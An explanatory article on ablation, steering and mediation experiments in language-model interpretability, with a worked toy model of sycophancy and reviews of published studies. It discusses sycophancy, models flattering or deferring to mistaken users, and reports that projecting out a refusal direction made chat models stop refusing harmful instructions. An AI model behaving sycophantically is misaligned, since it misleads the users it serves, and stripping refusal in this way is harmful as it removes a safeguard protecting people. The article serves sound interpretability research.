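# Necessity, Sufficiency and Causal Mediation in Ablation and Steering Experiments

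## What do ablation, steering and mediation experiments do to a model?

Ablation, steering and mediation analysis are experimental methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network contribute to its behaviour. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal computations. Each method changes a model while it runs and compares the result with an unmodified run. Ablation removes the information that a part normally carries, steering increases or decreases a part's activity, and mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a part.

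Much of this work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use these experiments to study behaviours such as sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy, and refusal, in which a model declines a request, usually a harmful one. Both are fairly easy to count. For example, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports how often a model that first answers a question correctly switches to a wrong answer after the user challenges it.

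### Activations, directions and coordinates

A language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They depend on the prompt, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training.

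Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer every token position has a running sum, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's vector and grows as each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation called normalisation:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

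h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Attn stands for the attention heads, which work in parallel and mostly carry information from one token position to another. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block of units called neurons that transforms each position separately. Interpretability researchers say that these parts "read from" and "write to" the stream. A part reads by applying a linear map to the stream and writes by adding its result back, according to an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal.

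After layer 15, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs in the first fifteen layers have added. A researcher can remove one contribution by subtracting it. Later layers then compute their contributions from the altered sum, so an early change can also change what those layers add.

A component here is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on in this way, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a direction. A direction is a fixed vector v in the space of a layer's activations. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, whereas the right combination of neurons may track one. A direction's coordinate is the amount of it present in an activation h. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) defines the coordinate, for a v of length 1,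 as the inner product v·h, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and a two-dimensional activation is h = (3, −1). The coordinate of h along v is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1. Ablation subtracts 1 × v, which gives (2.4, −1.8) and a coordinate of 0. Steering might instead add 2 × v to the original h, which gives (4.2, 0.6) and a coordinate of 3. Both operations leave the component of h perpendicular to v unchanged.

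Researchers commonly find a direction for a behaviour by averaging a model's activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu built their refusal direction for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They built their sycophancy directions from paired instructions that told the model to be sycophantic or not. Such a direction records a difference between two chosen sets of prompts, but the model's later layers may not use it.

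### Overwriting a value

A network's computation forms a graph in which each value depends on certain earlier values. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating this graph as a causal graph, with the prompt as the cause and the output as the effect. Any component on a path between the two may then be a mediator, meaning that the prompt's effect on the output passes through it.

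The notation for an intervention comes from the statistical theory of causation. The expression do(m = v) means that the researcher sets the component m to the value v, whatever the network would have computed. From here on, v can be a single number, such as the value of a coordinate. In practice, a program runs the prompt as usual until it reaches m, replaces the value computed there with v, and continues the run. This leaves everything upstream of m unchanged, while everything downstream is recomputed.

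Setting m to a value is different from observing that m has that value. Suppose m is a sycophancy coordinate and a researcher collects prompts on which it is high. Those prompts will tend to contain users' opinions, along with other features, such as a confident tone or a particular topic, any of which might explain why the model agrees. If the researcher instead applies do(m = high) on a neutral prompt, the user's words stay the same, and only m and whatever the network computes from it change.

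A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an intervention and compare the two outputs directly, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. The method is also very general. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) brings ablation-like erasure, mediation analysis and steering under a single theory of interventions. However, an intervention can set a component to a value that the network would never produce itself, far outside the component's natural range, which is the set of values it takes on ordinary inputs.

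### The three experiments

An ablation is the intervention do(m = r), where r is a replacement value that no longer carries the component's normal information about the prompt. It may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from another prompt, and the choice can change the conclusion. The researcher applies the ablation to prompts that normally produce the behaviour and checks whether the behaviour goes away. To ablate a direction, researchers usually use the subtraction shown above, which sets the coordinate to zero. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did this to the refusal direction at every layer, Qwen's refusal rate on 64 prompts fell from 93.8% to 6.3%.

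Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, where the researcher chooses the strength α. If v has length 1, this moves the coordinate m along v by exactly α, so the intervention is do(m = m + α), where the m on the right is the value that the network computed. The coordinate still depends on the prompt as it did before, but is shifted by a constant. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering lowered sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested, in one of them from 76.5% to 24.3%. Conversely, in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), adding a direction for sycophantic agreement made three models agree sycophantically more often, while their genuine agreement and their flattery stayed about the same.

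Mediation analysis compares a model's outputs on two prompts that differ only in the feature under study, and measures how much of the difference passes through m. The researcher saves the value of m from one run and writes it into the other, a method called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying some activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language. For sycophancy, the pair could be one question with and without the user's opinion. The result is an amount because part of the opinion's effect may pass through m (the indirect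 effect) and part may bypass it (the direct effect).

### Necessity, and three meanings of "sufficient"

Researchers often summarise such results by calling a component necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The meaning of these logical terms depends on the experiment, so it helps to distinguish four claims.

| Claim | What the researcher does | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity under a replacement | Gives the component a stated replacement value on stated inputs that normally produce the behaviour | The behaviour falls |
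| Sufficiency by pushing | Adds enough of a direction, whether or not the size of the push is natural | The behaviour appears |
| Sufficiency at natural values | Gives the component, on other inputs, the value it has on behaviour-producing inputs | The behaviour appears |
| Keep-only sufficiency | Keeps a set of components and ablates everything else | The behaviour persists |

Necessity in this sense is much weaker than in everyday use. It means that the behaviour dropped when this value replaced the component's usual one on these prompts, not that the behaviour is impossible without the component. It also comes in degrees. Barez and colleagues score it as one minus the ratio of the ablated model's performance to the normal model's. If a model sides with mistaken users 80% of the time normally and 20% of the time after an ablation, the component scores 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

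A component can also be sufficient in one sense but not another. If it produces a behaviour only when pushed to ten times its highest natural value, it passes the pushing test but fails the test at natural values.

Natural-value and keep-only sufficiency differ for a less obvious reason. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If we save the neuron's value from this prompt and write it into a run on random words, the model again predicts "Prize". The neuron is sufficient at natural values because its saved value already includes the effect of the head. If we instead run the original prompt and ablate everything but the neuron, including the head, the neuron has to compute its output from corrupted inputs, and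 the model fails to predict "Prize".

Published work uses the single word "sufficient" for all of these tests. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, call a set of features sufficient if adding the corresponding direction improves a model's reasoning in a language for which it had little training data. In one test, this raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B on Korean mathematics problems from 49.20% to 52.41%. The gain is real but modest, and they state that they do not claim logical sufficiency. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise says that steering "suggests sufficiency in a context".

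Heimersheim and Nanda instead call activations "sufficient to restore" a behaviour when values copied from a prompt that shows the behaviour bring it back on a prompt that does not. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, follows the same convention. The word "necessary" has no fixed meaning either. *reward-lens* reserves necessity for the test that copies in values from a contrasting example, and labels the result of zero ablation a "component-removal effect".

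Barez and colleagues use "sufficiency" in the keep-only sense in their main text. Their sufficiency score is the share of the original performance that remains when reference values replace everything outside the chosen components. In their appendix, they again define sufficiency with only the component active, but the test they prescribe is to copy the component's value from one run into another. The Nobel circuit shows that a component can pass this test without meeting the definition.

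*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses "sufficient" most loosely, applying it to any intervention on some components that shifts the model's average output distribution at all. By that standard, an ablation that removes a behaviour also demonstrates sufficiency, because it shifts the output.

None of these usages is a mistake, and most of the works describe the experiments behind their claims. But two papers can both report that a direction is sufficient for sycophancy on the basis of experiments that could have given opposite answers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey of one family of methods for extracting features from activations, sensibly concludes that necessity and sufficiency are meaningful only relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

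### A model small enough to work by hand

In a real transformer it is hard to see these differences, because thousands of components act at once. A model with one input, one mediator and one output makes them easier to follow. Let u be 1 if the user states a wrong opinion and 0 if the user states none. The mediator m, which one can think of as the coordinate of a sycophancy direction, and the agreement score y are

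m = 2 + 3u

y = 2u + m + um

and the model agrees with the wrong opinion when y exceeds 8. (With u = 0 there is no stated opinion, so "agreement" just means giving the same wrong answer unprompted.)

The mediator m is 2 when the user states no opinion, and a stated opinion raises it by 3. In the score, the term 2u is the effect of the opinion that bypasses the mediator, and the term m is the mediator's own contribution. The product um is an interaction that adds the mediator's value a second time, but only if the user has stated an opinion. Interactions like this are plausible in a real network, where a later layer may respond to a signal only when something else in the prompt is also present.

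Without any intervention the model has just two possible runs.

| Input | Mediator | Agreement score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0, no opinion | m = 2 + 0 = 2 | y = 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | No agreement |
| u = 1, wrong opinion | m = 2 + 3 = 5 | y = 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 | Agreement |

The natural range of m is therefore just 2 and 5. An intervention do(m = v) replaces the equation m = 2 + 3u with m = v and leaves u and the formula for y unchanged. Ablation, steering and mediation analysis all intervene on the model this way, but they differ in the value of v they use and the input they apply it to.

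Anyone can read this model's whole mechanism from two lines, but with a real network researchers have only the outcomes of their interventions. In one experiment by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, steering with a sycophancy direction lowered Qwen's mean sycophancy score, as judged by another language model, from 80.2 to 38.7. However, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a failure to find a workable direction for giving in to a user's pushback. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also warn that a direction which changes a behaviour under steering need not be one the model uses to produce that behaviour on its own. Suppose researchers do have a direction that works, so that removing it stops the model deferring to mistaken users and adding it restores the deference. What would those results show about the model's mechanism?

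## What does it show when removing a component stops a behaviour?

It shows that the behaviour depends on the component, at least for the prompts and replacement value tested. In the small model above, a wrong opinion (u = 1) gives an agreement score of 12, and the model agrees when the score is above 8. Setting m to zero lowers the score to y = 2 × 1 + 0 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the model stops agreeing. This means m is necessary for agreement when u = 1 and m is replaced with zero.

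The ablation result does not show that m is the model's "sycophancy component", that m computes whether to agree, or that the model could not agree without m. Each of these claims could be false and the result would be the same.

### An ablation from start to finish

To run an ablation, a researcher has to choose a component, a set of prompts, a replacement value, a metric and a control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports an experiment that shows all five choices clearly. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, replies to some requests with a clarifying question instead of an answer, which Jalal-Kamali calls a derail. The prompts were everyday requests with a slightly wrong tone or emphasis, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend, and Llama derailed on 42 of 100.

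A simple classifier could predict from Llama's activations, before the model had written a word, whether it was about to derail, with 87% accuracy against 50% for guessing. But a classifier trained on the activations of a much smaller Llama model, which had written none of the responses, still reached 72%, because some prompts are more ambiguous than others and any competent model's activations reflect that. These results show that the information is present in the activations, but it takes an intervention to find out whether the model uses it.

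The component in this case was a direction at layer 40, the average activation on derailing prompts minus the average on the rest. Jalal-Kamali built it from half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, because a vector with 8,192 entries fitted to 50 prompts can easily pick up quirks of those prompts. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. The second direction had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the first (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The test sets also included prompts that Llama had answered normally, which would reveal any new derails the ablation caused.

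The replacement was a coordinate of zero. For a direction d of length 1, the ablation turns each activation h into

h_new = h − (h·d)d

Researchers call this projecting out d. It is the subtraction from the two-dimensional example, generalised to any direction. The new coordinate along d is h·d − (h·d)(d·d), which is zero because d·d = 1.

Projecting out a direction d at a single layer often fails to keep it out of later layers. Suppose the residual stream's coordinate along d is 5 after layer 40, and a researcher sets it to zero there. Layer 41 still receives the rest of the residual stream, including whatever led earlier layers to write along d, and it may add 3d. The coordinate is then 3, and later layers can respond to it. For this reason, Jalal-Kamali projected out the direction at all 80 layers.

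If we ablate a direction across layers, we can't tell from the result at which layer it matters. A vector that tracks derailing at layer 40 might track something quite different at layer 5, and the ablation removes that too.

Llama answered each test prompt three times: once without any change, once with the fitted direction projected out, and once with a random direction projected out. A panel of six language models judged the number of derails, which was the metric.

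| Derails out of 50 prompts | No ablation | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test half | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second test half | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The direction's necessity score, as defined earlier, is 1 − 9/21 = 0.57 on the first half and 1 − 5/23 = 0.78 on the second. The changes on individual prompts better indicate how reliable these scores are. In the first half, 14 prompts stopped producing a derail and 2 started producing one. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. If the ablation had only changed responses at random, we would expect about as many prompts to start as to stop, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would be about 0.4%.

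Some derails remained in both halves, so the direction accounts for much of the behaviour but not all of it. Adding the direction increased derailing, and at the greatest strength Llama derailed on 86% of the test prompts, compared with 40% without steering. The paper's abstract describes this as a rise from 0%, but 0% is the rate under the strongest steering away from derailing.

### What the random direction controls for

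Removing any direction at 80 layers might change a model's behaviour. The random direction is a control for this. Removing it altered the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in the first half and 44 in the second, but barely changed the number of derails. So disturbing the text does not by itself explain the fall in derails.

Removing a random direction is a fairly gentle control, though, because in a space of 8,192 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given activation. The activation's coordinate along it is typically the activation's length divided by about 90, the square root of 8,192. Jalal-Kamali gives a median length of 12.1 at layer 40, so removing a random direction there would typically remove only about 0.13. The fitted direction may well have a much larger coordinate, in which case removing it disturbed the activation more, as well as in a more targeted way.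 A harder test would remove a direction with an equally large coordinate from an unrelated contrast, such as formal against informal prompts.

### Necessary, but for what reason?

Even with a perfect control, an ablation does not show that the component computes the behaviour. Suppose we change the small model so that m is always 5, whatever the user says, and keep the formula for y. The score is now 5 when the user states no opinion and 12 when the user states a wrong one, so the model still agrees only in the second case. Setting m to zero still lowers the score from 12 to 2 and stops the agreement. But this m contains no information about the user's opinion. It is more like a power supply, which the rest of the mechanism needs in order to work at all. (Replacing m with its average value, also 5, would have changed nothing, which is one reason why the choice of replacement matters.)

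Neuroscientists call a role like this permissive, as opposed to instructive. Briefly silencing a brain area can be misleading about its role. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed that temporary inactivation can abolish a skill that survives a permanent lesion of the same area. In songbirds, the inactivation upset activity in a downstream area, and the behaviour recovered once that area had readjusted, according to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*. Some of the first songs after the lesion were still severely degraded, as The Neurocritic's *This Week in Neuroblunders* (2015) points out. An ablated language model resembles the temporarily silenced bird more than the lesioned one, because its weights stay fixed. Its later layers cannot adapt to the unusual input, and their failure may be what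 stops the behaviour.

A successful ablation also does not show that the model has no other way to produce the behaviour. In the original small model, suppose u is larger for more insistent users. With m held at zero, the score is 2u, so it is 10 when u = 5 and the model agrees again. The ablation result was correct at u = 1 but does not hold at u = 5.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions. Adding the same direction made the model refuse harmless ones. They also report that disabling refusal had minimal effect on the model's other capabilities, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain why it stopped refusing.

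Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question is incomplete or assumes that the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts covering both kinds of refusal in three models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters. When they removed a direction derived from safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests. The directions for different kinds of refusal partly overlapped, typically with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

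I would not rely heavily on the exact size of the safety effect. Joad and colleagues note that they selected the harmful prompts partly because the models already refused them, so some of the fall was to be expected. On a pooled test set, removing the safety direction overturned only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse. A direction derived from a mixture of all 11 sets had a much broader effect, and they take this as evidence that the different kinds of refusal share a component. The 2024 finding may still hold for the harmful instructions it covered, but "this direction is necessary for refusal" is too broad a summary of it.

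### General damage and specificity

An ablation can also stop a behaviour by making the model worse at everything. Deleting a language model's first few layers would probably end both its sycophancy and its ability to write a sentence. Suppose the small model also does arithmetic, and gets the right answer exactly when m is above 1. The natural values of m are 2 and 5, so the arithmetic normally works. Setting m to zero stops the agreement but also breaks the arithmetic, which a researcher who measured only agreement would miss.

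Off-task controls check for this by running the same ablation on prompts that do not involve the behaviour. For sycophancy, they would test whether the ablated model still answers factual questions when the user gives no opinion, and whether it still agrees with users who are right. If agreement with correct users falls as much as agreement with mistaken ones, the ablation has removed agreement in general, or perhaps the model's ability to use what the user said. A random-direction control cannot detect this, because it compares different components on the same task.

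Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made both comparisons for circuits, which are sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. They used five models with between two and four billion parameters, and six tasks:

- addition
- Boolean logic
- working out which of two named people receives an object
- a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects
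- an easy and a hard set of science exam questions

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used a fast approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each component contributed to the right answer, and kept the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

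They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Since deleting a tenth of a network may do harm wherever the deletion falls, they also removed a random set of components from outside the circuit, of the same number and types, and defined

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model normally scores 90%, but scores 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35)/90 = 0.5. This definition excludes the ten-point drop caused by deleting the random set.

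To measure specificity, they calculated a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task lost when its own circuit was removed minus the average accuracy it lost when each of the other five tasks' circuits was removed. A gap of zero would mean that removing another task's circuit does just as much harm on average.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's top components that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
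| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Both kinds of circuit pass the necessity test, but the circuits of heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific to their tasks. On average, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own, mainly because the circuits share many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. These blocks are necessary for addition, but they are also necessary for answering science questions, so we learn little about how the model adds from the fact that they are necessary.

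The neuron circuits are much more specific, but they describe individual examples poorly. Only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example were in the circuit for its task. Li and Subramani repeated the work on Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders. On the task with two names, removing the features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own most important features instead reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. The model depended on different features for different sentences, which ablating the shared set could not reveal.

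In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit of heads and blocks contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. That left none outside the circuit for the random control set, so the set cannot have matched the circuit in composition. Part of the measured necessity may therefore just be the effect of losing MLP blocks. This does not affect the specificity gap, because it compares the circuits with one another.

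The circuits also depend heavily on the method used to find them. When Li and Subramani scored components a second way, the circuits of heads and blocks had a mean necessity of only 0.11 and a specificity gap of 5.4 points. For the same task, the circuits found by the two methods shared on average 23% of their combined components, whereas the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The contrast between the two kinds of circuit held under both methods, with gaps of at least 26.8 points for neurons, but one should be wary of calling any of these sets "the" circuit for a task.

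These results come from small models and tasks with short, fixed answers, and Li and Subramani caution that they apply less directly to interventions on directions. A direction is a much narrower target than an MLP block, so removing one may well disrupt other behaviour less. That still needs checking for each direction, and the published ablation results for Llama's derails do not include an off-task test. For circuits, at least, the lack of specificity was not an artefact of using zeros as the replacement values. With average values instead, the gap was 1.6 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 points for neurons.

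## How does the choice of replacement value change the result of an ablation?

The choice of replacement value can reverse the conclusion of an ablation. In the small model, setting m to zero stopped the agreement with a wrong opinion, which made m look necessary. On the same input, setting m to 3.5, its average over an even mix of prompts with and without an opinion, leaves the agreement in place, which makes m look unnecessary.

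A network can't run with a value left blank, because later layers compute with whatever number stands in the component's place. Oskin points out in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. So every ablation removes the component's normal information and also introduces something else.

### The replacement values in use

The component's value on prompt x is m(x), the model's normal output is f(x), and its output when the component is set to a is f(x; a). Several replacements also need a reference set of prompts, from which a prompt x′ is drawn at random. E is the average over such draws, and the loss L(p, q) measures how far output p is from output q.

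| Replacement | Value written | What it removes | What it inserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component contributes | A value that may lie outside the natural range |
| Mean | μ = E[m(x′)] | Whatever varies between reference prompts | A typical level, which may not occur on any actual prompt |
| Resample | m(x′) | The same | Information about an unrelated prompt |
| Paired prompt | m(x_pair) | Only what depends on the feature that differs | The value for the other version of that feature |
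| Noise | m(x) + random noise | Some of the information, depending on the strength of the noise | Random disturbance |
| Optimal | a* = the a that minimises E[L(f(x′; a), f(x′))] | The same as the mean | The constant that disturbs the output least |

Li and Janson (2024) introduced the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the prompt being tested, which covers the zero, mean, resampled and optimal values. The paired and noise replacements are partial ablations, because both can still carry information about the prompt. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney, the paired value might come from the same question without the suggestion, so it would still reflect the question's topic and wording.

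*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) writes a component's value as μ + δ(x), a constant part plus a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses the same distinction to make models smaller. Zeroing an attention head is equivalent to deleting it, because the head then adds nothing to the residual stream. Fixing the head at its mean is equivalent to replacing it with a bias, a constant vector that the model adds on every prompt. The "power supply" mediator from the previous section was always 5, so it had no deviation, and mean ablation had no effect. Zero ablation stopped the agreement because it removed the constant part.

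The reference set matters as much as the formula, because replacing a value with its mean removes only the variation within that set. Suppose a researcher studying sycophancy uses only prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion. In the small model, m is 5 on all of these prompts, so the mean, any resampled value and the optimal constant are also 5. All three ablations leave the model unchanged, and m appears to do nothing.

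Li and Janson ran into a small version of this problem because their prompts differed in length. At the last token position of the longest prompt, the "average" activation was that prompt's own activation. They avoided this by pooling the later positions.

Paired prompts are harder to use when they differ in length, because a model has separate activations at each token position and researchers copy them across position by position. Li and Janson's example is "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it, so the activation for "a" lands on "city" and the activation for "city" lands on "in". Deleting a user's opinion from a prompt causes the same misalignment, which a researcher can avoid by replacing the opinion with a neutral sentence of the same token length.

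### One component, four results

When the user states a wrong opinion, u = 1 and the score is y = 2 + m + m = 2 + 2m. The model agrees if y exceeds 8.

| Replacement | Value of m | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 12 | Agreement |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | No agreement |
| Mean of an even mix | 3.5 | 9 | Agreement |
| Paired prompt (no opinion) | 2 | 6 | No agreement |
| Resample from an even mix | 2 or 5 | 6 or 12 | Agreement half the time |

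On the necessity score used earlier, m scores 1 when it is replaced with zero or the paired value, 0 when it is replaced with the mean, and 0.5 when it is resampled. Each result is correct for its own experiment. If a paper reports only "we ablated m", readers can't tell which score to expect.

Resampling and mean ablation give the same average score in this example, since 6 and 12 average to 9. They still give different rates of agreement, because the model agrees only when the score is above a threshold. The two methods therefore appear to conflict only if a researcher counts answers instead of reporting average scores.

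The result of mean ablation also depends on the mix of reference prompts. If only one reference prompt in five contains an opinion, the mean of m is 2.6 and the score is 7.2, so the model no longer agrees. Two teams could run mean ablation on the same component of the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one used a larger share of prompts containing opinions.

Replacing m with either zero or the paired value stops the agreement, but the paired result is easier to interpret. The paired value, 2, is what m would have been if the user had stated no opinion, so the fall in the score from 12 to 6 is the opinion's indirect effect, the part that passes through m. Using zero lowers the score by another 4 points, to a level that has no such interpretation. Using zero also lowers the score from 2 to 0 when the user has stated no opinion and there is no such effect to remove.

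### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson begin their account of these differences with two ways a replacement can harm a model's output. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt that the component carried and later layers used. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information. A spoofed value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one. It may also conflict with the information in other components and push later layers into states that never arose in training.

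Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs, each with its own correct label, and that relies on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information were removed and the rest of the model responded sensibly, the classifier would give each label a probability of one half. Li and Janson measure the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Here it would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead copies in the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. The component carries one bit of information in both cases, so the extra loss comes entirely from the replacement value.

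This suggests a way to reduce spoofing, which is to look for the constant that does the least harm. Define the loss gap of a constant a as

g(a) = E[L(f(x′; a), f(x′))]

This compares the ablated model with its own normal output and ignores whether that output was correct, which suits a behaviour like sycophancy, where the normal output is often wrong. The optimal constant a* is the one that minimises g. Now take any replacement A that is independent of the prompt, whether it is fixed or random. Its loss gap satisfies

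gap(A) = E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

The equality holds because A is independent of the prompt, so the prompts paired with any value a have the same distribution as the reference set, and their expected loss is g(a). The inequality holds because an average of values of g can't be lower than the minimum of g. This proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation, so none of them can have a smaller gap than replacement with a*.

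The proof does not extend to paired values, which depend on the prompt. A partial ablation can easily give a smaller gap than the optimal constant because it removes very little. If the paired prompts are identical, the gap is zero.

We can find a* by hand for the small model. Let the reference set be an even mix of u = 0 and u = 1, and let the loss be the squared difference between the ablated and normal scores. With m fixed at a, the score is a instead of 2 when u = 0, and 2 + 2a instead of 12 when u = 1. The average loss is therefore

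g(a) = ½[(a − 2)² + (2a − 10)²]

Its derivative is 5a − 22, which is zero at a = 4.4.

| Replacement | Score at u = 0 (normally 2) | Score at u = 1 (normally 12) | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 52 |
| Resample | 2 or 5 | 6 or 12 | 11.25 |
| Mean (3.5) | 3.5 | 9 | 5.63 |
| Optimal (4.4) | 4.4 | 10.8 | 3.6 |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, at most 3.6 of the 52 points lost under zero ablation can be due to deletion. The constant 4.4 also contains no information about the prompt, so the other 48.4 points must come from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

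The optimal constant differs from the mean because of the interaction term. Li and Janson show that the mean is optimal under squared loss if the output is linear in the component and the slope is unrelated to the component's value. In the small model, the slope is 1 without an opinion and 2 with one, and m is also higher with one. Errors in m therefore change the output more when m is high, so the best constant is closer to 5 than the mean is.

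With m fixed at 4.4, the model still agrees at u = 1 and does not agree at u = 0, as it normally does. It doesn't need any information from m about the user's opinion to make these decisions, because the opinion also reaches the score directly. The paired result is also true, since the model would not have agreed at u = 1 if m had stayed at its no-opinion level of 2. The two ablations test different hypothetical situations, so the answer to "is m necessary?" depends on which situation is meant.

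"Spoofing" is a slightly misleading name for some of what it covers. Zeroing the always-5 mediator removes a constant that later layers depend on, but it gives them no false information about the prompt. Li and Janson's method still counts the whole effect as spoofing, since the optimal constant is 5 and the optimal gap is zero. That is reasonable for measuring information, but someone planning to delete the component would also want to know about the constant.

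### How much the choice matters in real networks

Li and Janson tested the replacements on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time. They made the paired prompts by swapping the names for other names chosen at random.

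| Replacement | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with the paired results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof guarantees that the optimal gap is smaller than the zero, mean and resample gaps, and the experiment measures how much smaller. For the median component, using the optimal constant avoided nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation, without giving the model any information about the prompt. These fractions may be underestimates, because Li and Janson found their constants by gradient descent, starting from the mean, and a better search could only lower the optimal gap.

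The rank correlations are more worrying for anyone using ablation to find important components. The rankings from zero ablation and paired ablation have a correlation of only 0.59, so a list of the "ten most important heads" could change a good deal with the method. If the choice of replacement only scaled the damage up or down, the order would stay the same.

For the median component, the paired gap is close to the optimal gap, but on average it is more than eight times as large. The paired replacement must therefore do far more damage for a few components. These may well be the ones that carry the names, because a paired prompt about Charlie and David supplies specific wrong names, which is spoofing of the first kind. So even a pair that differs in the right feature can insert misleading information about that feature.

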